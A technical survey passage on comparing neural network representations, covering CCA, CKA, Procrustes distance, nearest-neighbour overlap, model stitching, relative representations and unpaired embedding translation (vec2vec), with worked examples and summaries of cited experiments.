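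In *SVCCA*, Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) reduced each layer to the directions that account for 99 per cent of its variance before applying CCA, since they found that many of the remaining directions were mostly noise. With this step, the method loses part of CCA's invariance. Multiplying one neuron's activations by a hundred, for example, may make that neuron account for nearly all the variance, and the reduction then removes directions that it would otherwise have kept.

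The orthogonal Procrustes distance is what remains after rotating one representation to fit the other as closely as possible:

$$d(X,Y) = \min_{R^\top R = I} \|Y - XR\|_F^2 = \|X\|_F^2 + \|Y\|_F^2 - 2\|X^\top Y\|_*$$

The squared Frobenius norm $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of a matrix's squared entries, and $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the sum of its singular values. Rotating or reflecting a layer, or reordering its neurons, does not change the distance. Uniform rescaling changes it unless one first divides each matrix by its Frobenius norm, in which case the distance ranges from 0 for a perfect fit to 2.

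Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues proposed for neural networks, compares the tables of similarities directly. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ of $XX^\top$ is the dot product of the representations of inputs $i$ and $j$. CKA treats the two tables as long vectors and takes the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\sum_{i,j}(XX^\top)_{ij}\,(YY^\top)_{ij}}{\|XX^\top\|_F\,\|YY^\top\|_F} = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

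Rotating the activations or rescaling them uniformly leaves CKA unchanged, but stretching one direction more than another changes it. CKA also gives far more weight to directions with high variance. If one shared direction has activations ten times as large as another in both networks, it counts ten thousand times as much, whereas CCA counts both equally.

Nearest-neighbour overlap uses only the identity of each input's closest neighbours. If $\mathcal{N}_k^X(i)$ is the set of the $k$ inputs closest to input $i$ in $X$, the overlap is

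$$\frac{1}{Nk}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left|\mathcal{N}_k^X(i) \cap \mathcal{N}_k^Y(i)\right|$$

It stays the same under rotation, uniform rescaling, or any other change that keeps each input's distances to the others in the same order.

| Measure | Perfect score | Rotation | Uniform rescaling | Any invertible linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCA | 1 | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| SVCCA | 1 | No effect | No effect | No effect only if the 99% cut keeps the same subspace |
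| Procrustes distance | 0 | No effect | No effect after normalising | Changes the score |
| Linear CKA | 1 | No effect | No effect | Changes the score |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap | 1 | No effect | No effect | Changes the score |

In their dispute with Raghu and colleagues, Kornblith and colleagues objected to CCA's invariance to every invertible linear map. Their proof supposes that $X$ and $Y$ are two representations with at least as many neurons as inputs, both of rank $N$ (before subtracting the means). Then $XA = Y$ for some invertible matrix $A$. If a measure $s$ is invariant to such maps, then $s(X,Z) = s(XA,Z) = s(Y,Z)$ for any third representation $Z$, so $s$ cannot distinguish $X$ from $Y$, even if $Y$ is random noise. With 400 images and 512 neurons, for example, weighted sums of the neurons can usually produce any pattern of 400 values, so CCA finds a perfect match between almost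 any two layers.

More images would solve that problem, but Kornblith and colleagues also objected to ignoring the scale of a direction. Scale carries information, because networks trained from different seeds develop similar high-variance directions. A measure that ignores scale gives the same score to two networks that share only their largest directions as it gives to two that share only their smallest.

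### Six inputs on which the measures disagree

Suppose each of two networks represents six inputs with a single neuron, as follows.

| Input | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation in A | 0 | 1 | 3 | 100 | 101 | 103 |
| Activation in B | 0 | 3 | 1 | 100 | 103 | 101 |
| Nearest input in A | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Nearest input in B | 3 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 4 |

With one neuron per network, linear CKA reduces to the squared correlation. The mean activation is $308/6 \approx 51.3$ in both networks. After subtracting it, the squares of the activations sum to 15,009.3 in each network, and the products of A's and B's activations sum to 15,001.3. Therefore

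$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{15{,}001.3^2}{15{,}009.3 \times 15{,}009.3} \approx 0.9995^2 \approx 0.999$$

The nearest-neighbour overlap at $k=1$ is 0, because no input has the same nearest neighbour in both networks.

CKA is high because nearly all the variance comes from the gap between the first three inputs and the last three, which is the same in A and B. CCA (0.9995) and the normalised Procrustes distance (about 0.001) also show high similarity. Two image classifiers would produce this pattern if both separated animals from vehicles but differed in which dogs they placed closest together. The neighbour overlap rises from 0 at $k=1$ to 1 at $k=2$, because at $k=2$ every input's neighbours are the other two members of its group.

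CKA can also be low when the nearest neighbours match exactly. Let network C be the same as A except that input 6 has an activation of 10,000 instead of 103. Every input keeps its nearest neighbour, so the overlap between A and C at $k=1$ is 1, but their CKA is only 0.22. A claim that two networks are similar is therefore ambiguous unless it names the measure.

### What the measures found in supervised networks

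Raghu and colleagues trained two copies of a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 from different initial weights. They used SVCCA to compare matching layers and found that the first and last layers were similar across the two copies, and the middle layers less so. Wang and colleagues later found a similar pattern when they compared groups of neurons.

Raghu and colleagues also tested how much the network relies on the directions that SVCCA ranked highest when comparing the two copies. When they projected a layer of 512 neurons onto the top 25 directions without retraining, the network classified images almost as accurately as before. When they instead kept individual neurons, either chosen at random or the most active, they needed far more than 25 to do as well. Even 100 well-chosen neurons were less accurate than the top 20 directions, so each direction must be spread over at least five neurons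 on average. Two networks can therefore share most of what they need for the task even if few of their neurons match.

Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, argued that averaging all the canonical correlations underestimates similarity. Many of the correlations between a layer and its own final state were still changing after the network's accuracy had levelled off, which suggested that the directions involved were noise. Their projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) replaces the plain average with a weighted one:

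$$d = 1 - \sum_i \alpha_i \rho_i, \qquad \alpha_i \propto \sum_j |\langle h_i, x_j\rangle|$$

Here $h_i$ is the $i$-th canonical direction in the first layer and $x_j$ is the activation vector of that layer's $j$-th neuron. A direction gets more weight if it accounts for more of the layer's activity.

They used this distance to compare networks that generalise with networks that can only memorise. Five networks learned CIFAR-10 with the correct labels, and five learned it with randomly shuffled labels, using the same shuffle for all five. Both groups reached almost zero error on the training images. In the early layers, the generalising networks were about as similar to each other as the memorising networks were. In the later layers, the generalising networks were much more alike than the memorising ones, which resembled each other no more than they resembled the generalising networks. This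 is evidence that learning real structure in the images makes networks converge, although even the generalising networks still differed considerably in their later layers.

Wider networks also learned more similar representations. Morcos and colleagues trained groups of five networks with between a quarter and seven times the usual number of filters, and the distance between networks in a group shrank as they widened. This distance had a correlation of -0.96 with accuracy on new images. Width alone could explain the correlation, since wider networks were both more accurate and more alike, so the result does not show that more similar networks of the same width are more accurate.

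In a third experiment, 200 networks with the same architecture but different learning rates (the size of each training step) fell into five clusters that matched their learning rates. All had similar training error, and many had similar accuracy on new images. The same clusters appeared when the researchers measured how well each network performed as they deleted its filters. Training settings can therefore lead networks to different solutions even when the data and architecture are the same.

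To test the measures, Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of a ten-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 from different seeds. For each layer in one copy, they used each measure to find the most similar layer in another copy, then checked whether it was at the same depth. CKA identified the correct layer 99.3 per cent of the time. Linear regression, which predicts one layer's neurons from the other's, was right 45.4 per cent of the time, the better version of SVCCA 15.1 per cent, PWCCA 11.1 per cent, and plain CCA between 1.4 and 10.6 per cent. In transformers, where all the layers had the same width, every measure did better than chance.

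A score of 99.3 per cent on this test means that 99.3 per cent of layers resemble their counterparts more than they resemble any other layer. This could be true even if a layer and its counterpart share little.

To find out what the layers share, Kornblith and colleagues took the main directions of variation among images in one network and checked whether the other network's similarity table acted on them in the same way. It did for the largest directions, which were far fewer than the neurons in the layer. In the last layer before the output, which has 64 neurons, the networks shared about ten directions, and CIFAR-10 has ten classes. CKA depends mainly on these few large directions, which helps explain why it can be high between networks whose neurons mostly fail to match.

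As the networks became wider, CKA between them approached 1, sooner in early layers than in later ones. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that unrelated representations also score higher on CKA as they widen, so part of such a rise can be due to chance. In another comparison, networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, had similar early layers but different later ones. The trained networks were much less similar to untrained ones, so the architecture alone did not produce the agreement.

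### Moving CKA without changing what a network does

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, proved that moving some of the inputs can make CKA fall sharply. Take a representation, make a copy, and split the inputs in the copy into two groups. Let $S$ be the smaller group, with a share $\rho$ of the inputs, and move the other group a distance $c$ in any direction. As $c$ grows, the CKA between the original and the copy approaches

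$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\|\bar{x}_S\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\|x\|^2}\cdot\sqrt{d_{\mathrm{PR}}}$$

where $\bar{x}_S$ is the mean of group $S$ before the move, and $d_{\mathrm{PR}}$ is an estimate of how many dimensions the representation really uses. Moving a single input is a special case, with that input as $S$. For networks A and C above, $\rho = 1/6$, the three factors are 0.2, 1.07 and 1, and the limit is 0.21, close to the 0.22 found at an activation of 10,000. With 10,000 inputs instead of six, the first factor would be about 0.0001.

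Such a shift need not affect the network's output, for example if the next layer's weights are orthogonal to the direction of the shift. Davari and colleagues demonstrated this on the last hidden layer of a CIFAR-10 network by moving the representations of one class further from the rest without crossing the boundaries between classes. CKA between the original and altered representations fell to nearly 0, although the same linear classifier could still label more than 90 per cent of the images correctly from either version.

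They then retrained a network to produce a chosen pattern of CKA scores between its own layers while keeping its outputs the same. The original network classified 85.9 per cent of images correctly, compared with 85.5 per cent for a version trained to maximise the CKA between all layers and 85.4 per cent for one trained to minimise it. They also trained versions whose charts of scores formed pictures, including a Christmas tree and a carrot, with accuracy between 85.3 and 85.7 per cent. In the high-CKA version, they found that training had moved some images of a single class away from the rest, much as in the theorem.

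Ordinary training does not aim for a particular CKA score, and Davari and colleagues write that some of these changes may not occur in many applications. But outliers do occur in practice. Davari and colleagues cite Nguyen and colleagues, who found that a few dominant images caused the high CKA scores between the later layers of very large networks. *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026) found that strongly perturbing 2 per cent of the inputs reduced CKA to nearly 0, although the other 98 per cent were identical. A score based on mutual nearest neighbours also fell to nearly 0. That is harder to explain, because the simple overlap defined above should fall only slightly when 98 per cent of the inputs stay where they are.

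### Testing the measures against behaviour

CKA can also stay high when a representation has lost useful information. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, deleted directions from the last layer of BERT, a language model, starting with those of lowest variance. For each measure, they recorded when the difference from the intact layer exceeded the usual difference between networks trained from different random seeds. The difference measured by CKA passed this threshold only after they had deleted 97 per cent of the directions. By then, the accuracy of a linear probe that classified sentences as positive or negative had fallen from 80 to 63 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The Procrustes distance passed the threshold at about 85 per cent of directions deleted, when the probe's accuracy was 70 per cent, and PWCCA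 at about 55 per cent, when it was 75 per cent.

This happens because CKA gives more weight to directions with large singular values. Suppose a layer has two directions, with singular values 10 and 1, and we delete the second. CKA between the old and new layers is $100/\sqrt{10{,}001} \approx 0.99995$, where 1 would mean no change. The normalised Procrustes distance is about 0.01 out of a possible 2. Relative to each measure's range, the change in Procrustes distance is about a hundred times as large as the change in CKA.

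PWCCA had the opposite weakness. It placed layer 7 of one BERT model further from layer 7 of a BERT model trained with a different seed than from any other layer in the same model. Ding and colleagues therefore tested the measures more systematically. They took the representation with the highest accuracy on a task and checked whether representations that a measure placed further from it also differed more from it in accuracy. A rank correlation of 1 between distance and difference in accuracy would mean that the two always increase together.

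| What varied among the language models | Accuracy compared | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer and seed | Sentiment probe | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Deleted directions and seed | Sentiment probe | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Sentences that defeat a word-overlap shortcut | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Sentences with antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
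| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Sentences with numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

No measure was best in every test, but the Procrustes distance was always close to the best in the first three. All three measures did poorly in the last two, where the models had been trained from scratch with different seeds and were tested on unusual sentences. Results were similar for image classifiers. Among 100 small ResNets, the rank correlation with accuracy on corrupted images was 0.06 for Procrustes and 0.04 for CKA. So similarity on ordinary images is a poor predictor of whether two networks will respond alike to corrupted ones.

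The size of a CKA score is also hard to interpret. *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field* (2024) found that versions of CKA with different kernels, statistical estimators or final scoring steps gave different results on the same data. According to *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025), the scores have no intuitive meaning. Davari and colleagues recommend using several measures together and relating each measure's result to the kind of similarity it captures.

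### Stating which differences count

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that any claim about representations should state which changes leave a representation essentially the same. These changes form a group, and two representations are equivalent if some change in the group turns one into the other. They consider three main groups, each contained in the next. The smallest allows shifts and rotations, the second adds uniform rescaling, and the third allows any invertible linear map plus a shift.

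They apply this to the Platonic representation hypothesis, the claim that increasingly capable networks converge on one shared statistical model of reality. Under the largest group, convergence can be nearly trivial, for the reason Kornblith and colleagues gave. Under the smallest, networks would have to match in absolute distances, which models with different widths and objectives generally cannot do. Most published tests use a group close to the middle one, but only because CKA and nearest-neighbour overlap happen to have those invariances.

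A claim of convergence must also specify the inputs, since two networks may match on one set of images and differ on another. For example, Morcos and colleagues' memorising networks produced nearly identical outputs on the training images but not on new ones.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, rank standards of agreement by strength. Two networks that agree exactly on all distances must also agree on the order of those distances, and therefore on every input's nearest neighbours. But two networks can meet a weak standard and fail a stronger one. Shi and colleagues argue that several recent studies disagree about convergence because they applied different standards. As with the three senses of sameness, a stronger match guarantees a weaker one only when the stronger match is exact. Networks A and B, for example, have a high CKA but share no nearest neighbours.

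Yao and colleagues add that the choice of group is not entirely free. If a change to the weights leaves the network's function the same, any property that the change alters is not a property of the function. Rescaling ReLU neurons is such a change, and it can alter the layer's CKA with another network. By this standard, CKA between such layers depends on the particular weights and not only on the functions they compute.

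One objection is that training produces one particular set of weights, whose geometry is a fact about the network that people actually use. Yao and colleagues accept this, but reply that researchers must show the geometry recurs across seeds and training runs before attributing it to anything more general. Kornblith and colleagues' comparison of ten seeds provides such evidence for small networks trained on CIFAR-10, though mainly for the few directions with the most variance.

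## Can one network use another network's representations?

Researchers test whether one network's representation can replace another's by feeding it into the other network's later layers. If the combined network performs well, the representation can serve as a replacement, even if the two networks' neurons or distances don't match.

### Stitching two networks together

Stitching joins the early layers of one network (the sender) to the late layers of another (the receiver). Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, introduced the method, and Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, developed it into a general test. It has four steps:

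1. Train the two networks separately, then freeze all their weights.
2. Keep the sender's layers up to layer $\ell$ and the receiver's layers after it.
3. Put a small connecting layer between them and train only that layer, usually to classify labelled images.
4. Measure the error of the combined network on new images and subtract the receiver's own error.

If $B_{\le\ell}$ is the sender's part, $A_{>\ell}$ the receiver's part and $s$ the connecting layer, the result is the stitching penalty:

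$$\text{penalty} = \mathrm{error}(A_{>\ell} \circ s \circ B_{\le\ell}) - \mathrm{error}(A)$$

In a convolutional network, $s$ is usually a 1×1 convolution, which applies the same linear map at every position in the image. It can mix the neurons at one position but cannot combine information from different positions.

A connecting layer is necessary because even two networks that differ only in the order of their neurons would not work together without one. When Lenc and Vedaldi left it out, the combined networks misclassified more than 99 per cent of ImageNet photographs. The layer also has to be simple. Bansal and colleagues found that if they retrained all the later layers instead, the test could fail to distinguish a trained sender from an untrained one.

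Lenc and Vedaldi used AlexNet as the receiver. Their three senders had similar architectures, but one was trained on photographs from ImageNet, one on a collection of scene photographs called Places, and one on a mixture of both. AlexNet alone had an error of 43 per cent on ImageNet.

| Stitched after | Sender trained on ImageNet | Sender trained on both | Sender trained on Places |
|---|---|---|---|
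| Layer 1 | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| Layer 2 | 46% | 46% | 47% |
| Layer 3 | 46% | 47% | 50% |
| Layer 4 | 46% | 49% | 54% |
| Layer 5 | 50% | 52% | 65% |

The first two layers were nearly interchangeable regardless of the training data. By the fifth layer, the network trained only on scenes had a penalty of 22 percentage points, but the combination still did far better than chance on a thousand classes.

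### Supervised and self-supervised networks

Bansal and colleagues first stitched CIFAR-10 networks that differed only in their random seed. They tested several architectures, including ResNets of different widths and a vision transformer, and the penalty was at most 3 percentage points at any layer. With neuron matching, by contrast, few neurons in the middle layers have a counterpart.

They then used a supervised ResNet-50 as the receiver and three self-supervised ResNet-50s as senders, trained with SimCLR, SwAV and DINO. On ImageNet, the penalty was at most about 5 points at any layer. In a similar test with SimCLR on CIFAR-10, it was at most 3 points, about the same as for a second supervised network with a different seed, and stitching also worked with the SimCLR network as the receiver. Yet CKA between the SimCLR and supervised networks ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 across layers. Bansal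 and colleagues concluded that the two networks differ mainly in directions that do not matter for classification. CKA counts such directions if they have enough variance, whereas a connecting layer can discard them.

*Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) shows that kernel alignment, the kind of similarity that CKA measures, can bound the error after stitching. Well-aligned representations should therefore stitch well, but successful stitching doesn't imply close alignment.

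As a control, Bansal and colleagues used an untrained network as the sender. The penalty was high in later layers but low in the first few, so successful stitching in those early layers is weak evidence that training has led to the same features. Stitching at the last layer is uninformative for a different reason. If $h$ is the sender's last representation and $W$ is the receiver's final linear classifier, the combined network computes $W s h$, which is a linear function of $h$. As long as the rows of $W$ are linearly independent, training $s$ can produce any linear classifier of $h$, so stitching here is equivalent to training a linear probe. The middle layers therefore provide the better test.

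Stitching can also show that one representation is more useful than another, which a symmetric score like CKA cannot. When Bansal and colleagues put the early layers of a wide network into a narrow one, the narrow network improved, but the reverse did not work.

### Describing inputs by their similarity to anchors

Stitching requires a new connecting layer for every pair of networks. Moschella and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, avoid this by changing how they describe each input. They choose a fixed set of inputs, called anchors, and pass them through both networks. They then replace each representation $x$ with its cosine similarities to the anchors' representations $a_1, \dots, a_K$:

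$$r(x) = [\cos(x, a_1), \dots, \cos(x, a_K)]$$

Suppose that network A represents two anchor images as $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and a third image as $(3,4)$. The third vector has length 5, so its relative representation is $(3/5, 4/5) = (0.6, 0.8)$. Network B has the same representation as A, but rotated by 90 degrees and doubled in size. Its anchors are at $(0,2)$ and $(-2,0)$, and the third image is at $(-8,6)$. The cosines are

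$$\frac{6 \times 2}{10 \times 2} = 0.6 \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{(-8) \times (-2)}{10 \times 2} = 0.8$$

The coordinates in A and B look unrelated, but the relative representations are identical. A classifier trained on A's relative representations would therefore work on B's without further training.

This works only if the angles between representations match across the networks. Suppose network C is the same as A except that its first coordinate is three times as large. The anchors are at $(3,0)$ and $(0,1)$ and the third image is at $(9,4)$, so its relative representation is about $(0.91, 0.41)$. A trained connecting layer could undo this stretch, but using relative representations does not. So if two networks can be exchanged using relative representations, that is better evidence of shared geometry than a successful stitch.

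According to *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026), the method works between networks with different seeds or architectures, and between languages if the anchors are translations of each other. Moschella and colleagues left open how the choice of anchors affects how much the relative representation can express.

### One rotation for both images and text

If all angles match between two networks' representations, a single rotation or reflection (an orthogonal map) should turn one representation into the other. In *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning*, Gupta, Kansal and colleagues (2026) looked for such a map between models that learn to match images with text. They compared OpenAI's CLIP with SigLIP, FLAVA and a CLIP trained on another dataset.

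For each pair of models, Gupta and colleagues passed the same photographs of pets through both image networks, subtracted the means and found the best-fitting orthogonal map $Q$. The mapping raised the cosine similarity between the two models' vectors for the same photograph from near 0 to about 0.8–0.9. The same $Q$ also brought the models' text vectors much closer together, although it had been fitted only to images. A good fit on images did not guarantee this, because such models place images and texts in separate regions of the space, and many maps that agree on the images would disagree on the texts.

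They also prove when this must happen. Let $f$ and $g$ be the image and text networks of one model and $\tilde f$ and $\tilde g$ those of the other, all with outputs of length 1 and the same number of dimensions. Suppose the models agree on how similar each image is to a set of anchor texts, and each text to a set of anchor images. If the columns of $G$ and $\tilde G$ are the two models' vectors for the anchor texts, then

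$$\tilde G^\top \tilde f(x) = G^\top f(x), \quad \text{so} \quad \tilde f(x) = A f(x) \ \text{ with } \ A = (\tilde G^\top)^{-1} G^\top$$

provided that $\tilde G$ is invertible. The agreement on the anchor images then gives $g(y) = A^\top \tilde g(y)$. Since $f(x)$ and $Af(x)$ both have length 1, $f(x)^\top (A^\top A - I) f(x) = 0$ for every image. If the images are varied enough, this is possible only if $A^\top A = I$. The map $A$ is then orthogonal, and $\tilde g(y) = A g(y)$, so the same map works for text. Gupta and colleagues extend the proof to approximate agreement. The proof does not explain why separately trained models should agree on these similarities in the first place.

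Photographs from 10 to 15 classes were enough to fit the map, which then worked on the other classes. A map fitted to pets also worked on Caltech-101, a collection of images of many kinds of objects. More flexible maps, both linear and non-linear, fitted the images better but transferred worse to text. So a close fit to the training data can come from the map's flexibility.

Gupta and colleagues mainly tested whether the mapped vectors still identified the right class, not whether they preserved finer distinctions. All the models had learned by matching images with text, so the result does not show that a rotation would link CLIP to a model trained without text, such as DINOv2.

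### Translating between text models without pairs

All the methods so far require passing the same inputs through both networks. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, dropped this requirement for text-embedding models, which turn a passage of text into a single vector. Their method, vec2vec, is trained to translate between two models' vectors using a million vectors from each, with no passages in common.

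The translator consists of small neural networks. An input adapter for each model ($A_1$, $A_2$) maps its vectors into a shared space, a common network $T$ processes them, and an output adapter ($B_1$, $B_2$) maps them into one model's space. The translation from model 1 to model 2 is $F_1 = B_2 \circ T \circ A_1$, and the reverse is $F_2 = B_1 \circ T \circ A_2$. Training combines four losses:

- **Adversarial loss.** Additional networks learn to tell translated vectors from real ones, and the translator learns to make this impossible. The same happens in the shared space, where vectors from the two models should become indistinguishable.
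- **Reconstruction loss.** A vector mapped into the shared space and back to its own model's space should return unchanged.
- **Cycle-consistency loss.** A vector translated into the other model's space and back should also return unchanged, which training enforces by minimising $\mathbb{E}\|F_2(F_1(x)) - x\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\|F_1(F_2(y)) - y\|^2$.
- **Vector-space preservation.** The dot products between translated vectors should be consistent with those in the target space.

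With the adversarial loss alone, a translator could produce realistic vectors but give a passage about football the vector for one about cooking. Cycle consistency does not rule this out either, because the reverse translation could undo the swap. The loss that preserves dot products penalises such swaps, since the football passage would then have the wrong neighbours. When Jha and colleagues removed this loss for one pair of models, the share of vectors matched correctly fell from 91 per cent to 0. Removing the cycle-consistency loss or the adversarial loss in the shared space had the same effect.

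Each translation was tested by finding the closest real vector among 8,192 candidates. Across the 20 directions of translation between five text models, that vector belonged to the right passage 82 to 100 per cent of the time. Six of these directions are poor evidence, because the models shared the BERT architecture and their vectors matched almost perfectly even without translation. In the other 14, matching without translation almost never worked, but vec2vec's translations matched the right passage at least 82 per cent of the time.

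Cosine similarity would have been a misleading test. For one pair of models, both vec2vec and a standard matching method produced vectors with an average cosine similarity of 0.83 to the correct ones. But vec2vec found the right passage 84 per cent of the time, while the standard method almost never did.

*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) helps explain what makes unpaired translation possible. If each model's vectors have the same variance in every direction, their means and covariances can't be used to find the rotation between the two spaces. Knowing both models' vectors for the same $k$ inputs, in general position, is enough to determine a rotation in $k$ dimensions. Without such pairs, the rotation has to be inferred from the finer shape of each distribution, such as its clusters. The success of vec2vec is therefore evidence that different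 text models produce distributions with similar and quite distinctive shapes.

The evidence is weaker outside the original setting:

| Test of vec2vec | Correct matches |
|---|---|
| Five text models, text like the training text | 82–100% |
| Medical records, models with different underlying architectures | 1–60% |
| From a text model to CLIP's text vectors | 0–35% |
| From CLIP's text vectors to a text model | 0–72% |
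| One pair of models, only 10,000 vectors from the first | 1% |
| The same pair, 50,000 vectors from the first | 81% |

Training vec2vec was also unstable, so Jha and colleagues ran it from several starting points and kept the best result. Dar's *mini-vec2vec* (2025) is a simpler and more stable method. It clusters each model's vectors, then matches clusters across the models by comparing each model's table of similarities between clusters. The matched cluster centres serve as anchors for relative representations, which are used to find approximate pairs of vectors for fitting an orthogonal map. After further refinement, the method matched or exceeded vec2vec's results with 60,000 vectors instead of two million. The final map is linear and close to orthogonal, which suggests that the spaces of these text models differ mainly by a rotation. However, Dar tested the same models as Jha and colleagues,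 and in both studies the two sets of passages came from the same source.

*From Pairwise to Collective* (2026) first combines the representations of several image models into one space and those of several text models into another, using inputs shared within each group. It then looks for a single map between the two spaces without using matched image-text pairs.

### Does a successful stitch show shared information?

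According to Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) achieved high accuracy in *Model Stitching* even when they stitched a late layer of one network to a much earlier layer of another. This was an early sign of a problem with stitching, because the two layers should hold quite different information. Hernandez and colleagues still took successful stitching to mean that the layers encode similar things. Smith and colleagues set out to show that stitching can succeed without such similarity.

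Researchers trained one network to classify handwritten digits by shape, which it did with 99 per cent accuracy, and another to classify plain patches of colour. They then trained a connecting layer from the colour network to the digit network, using only patches of colour. The combined network classified every colour correctly, whichever layer they stitched at. The patches contained no shapes, so no information about shape could have passed between the networks.

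They also replaced the sender with random noise. For each class they chose a random vector, then made thousands of slightly different copies of it. When they stitched this noise into a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the network classified it with 97 per cent accuracy at the third block and 100 per cent from the fourth onwards, compared with 76 per cent on real photographs. They also stitched an ImageNet network into one trained to recognise birdsong. When joined just before the final classifier, the two networks correctly labelled 88 per cent of photographs from ten classes, although the birdsong network reached only 78 per cent on its own task.

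The likely reason is that the sender's classes form separate clusters. If ten clusters have linearly independent centres $m_1, \dots, m_{10}$, then for any ten target points $t_1, \dots, t_{10}$, some linear map $S$ satisfies $S m_c = t_c$ for every class $c$. Training can therefore choose targets that the receiver already assigns to ten different classes, whatever the clusters originally represented. In keeping with this, Smith and colleagues stitched a digit network to itself so that it labelled every digit as the next one, such as a 7 as an 8. Accuracy fell when they spread out the noise clusters until the clusters overlapped.

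These results show that two networks can be stitched together successfully without using the same information, but they do not show that Bansal and colleagues' networks used different information. In the experiments with noise and plain colours, Smith and colleagues trained the connecting layer on a task that the receiver had never learned, to rule out leaks of the relevant information. They acknowledge that this departs from the original test. Another of their experiments stayed closer to it. Colour and shape both predicted the label, and a network trained to use only colour stitched well into one trained to use only shape.

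Stitching does not always work. Stitching in the noise at the first two blocks of the ImageNet network gave less than 5 per cent accuracy. A network trained on pictures with altered textures, which forces it to rely on shape, reached at most 49 per cent when stitched into the ordinary ImageNet network. Smith and colleagues point out that even a failure is ambiguous, because training may not have found a connecting layer that works.

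### Stricter tests

*How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) proposes direct matching as a remedy, which trains the connecting layer to reproduce the receiver's own activations instead of the correct labels. This is not enough on its own. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* describes a network that had learned to classify CIFAR-10 images from a single coloured pixel added to each, yet appeared similar to an ordinary network in the deep layers even with direct matching.

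That paper's remedy is to check which inputs the sender represents identically. For each training image, the researchers adjust random noise until the sender represents it in almost the same way as the image. They then train the connecting layer on these artificial images, using the receiver's response to each one as the target. If both networks are insensitive to the same differences, the receiver responds to each artificial image much as it would to the original, and the connecting layer learns a useful map. Otherwise, the targets are misleading and the combined network does badly on ordinary images.

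With this test, agreement between the coloured-pixel network and the ordinary one fell to chance. A SimCLR network agreed with the ordinary one more than the coloured-pixel network did, but less than a second supervised network trained from a different seed did. Supervised and self-supervised networks therefore appear less alike here than in Bansal and colleagues' experiments, where SimCLR had about the same penalty as a second seed. The researchers who used the new test acknowledge that there is no independent measure of true similarity to check it against.

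Restricting the connecting layer to a rotation also helps, because a rotation cannot change the distances between clusters. However, ten clusters that are all equally far apart can still be rotated into any order. Testing the map on classes not used to fit it addresses this problem, because a map that paired clusters arbitrarily would not be expected to work on new ones. Gupta and colleagues' map passed this test and also worked on text. Their result is therefore better evidence of shared structure than a low stitching penalty, although it covers a narrower set of models.

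### Equal outputs from different internals

Stitching evaluates representations by the outputs they lead to, but very different internal computations can produce identical outputs. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar and colleagues (2025) compared small networks that each draw a single picture. Some came from Picbreeder, a project in which pictures evolved through an open-ended search, and others learned to draw the same pictures by ordinary gradient training. Displaying each hidden neuron's activity as an image showed that the evolved networks built their picture from orderly components, while the trained ones used fragmented and tangled patterns. Kumar and colleagues call this second kind a fractured entangled representation and suggest that large models may have it too, despite performing well.

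Neurons may be the wrong unit to compare, since a rotation alone can make orderly neurons look tangled. Kumar and colleagues discuss rotation in an appendix. However, Brown and colleagues found that later layers cannot always compensate for a rotation. It is less clear how far the comparison applies to large models, because a network that draws one picture can succeed with almost any internal organisation, while one trained on millions of photographs also has to work on new ones.

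## What matters more, the architecture or the training objective?

When researchers compare the final layers of many image models, the models tend to group by training objective more than by architecture. The pattern is hard to interpret because most published models differ in several ways at once. As Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Data or Language Supervision*, the official CLIP was trained for 32 passes over 400 million captioned images, while DINO was trained for 300 passes over 1.28 million images. A difference between their representations could come from training on captions or from the other differences in data.

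Two networks can differ in architecture, training objective, training data and data augmentation (random alterations to each training image, such as crops and colour changes). To isolate the effect of one factor, researchers have to change it and keep the other three fixed.

| Factor | Comparison that isolates it | What often changes with it |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | A convolutional network and a transformer with the same objective, images and augmentation | Number of layers, training settings |
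| Objective | One architecture trained on the same images with two objectives | Augmentation, length of training |
| Training data | One architecture and objective, different images | The classes or captions that come with the images |
| Augmentation | One architecture, objective and set of images, different alterations | The objective itself, in methods such as SimCLR |

Augmentation is the hardest factor to separate from the training objective. A supervised classifier can learn from unaltered photographs, but SimCLR's objective is to match two altered views of the same photograph, so changing the alterations changes what the network has to learn.

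### Different objectives in the same architecture

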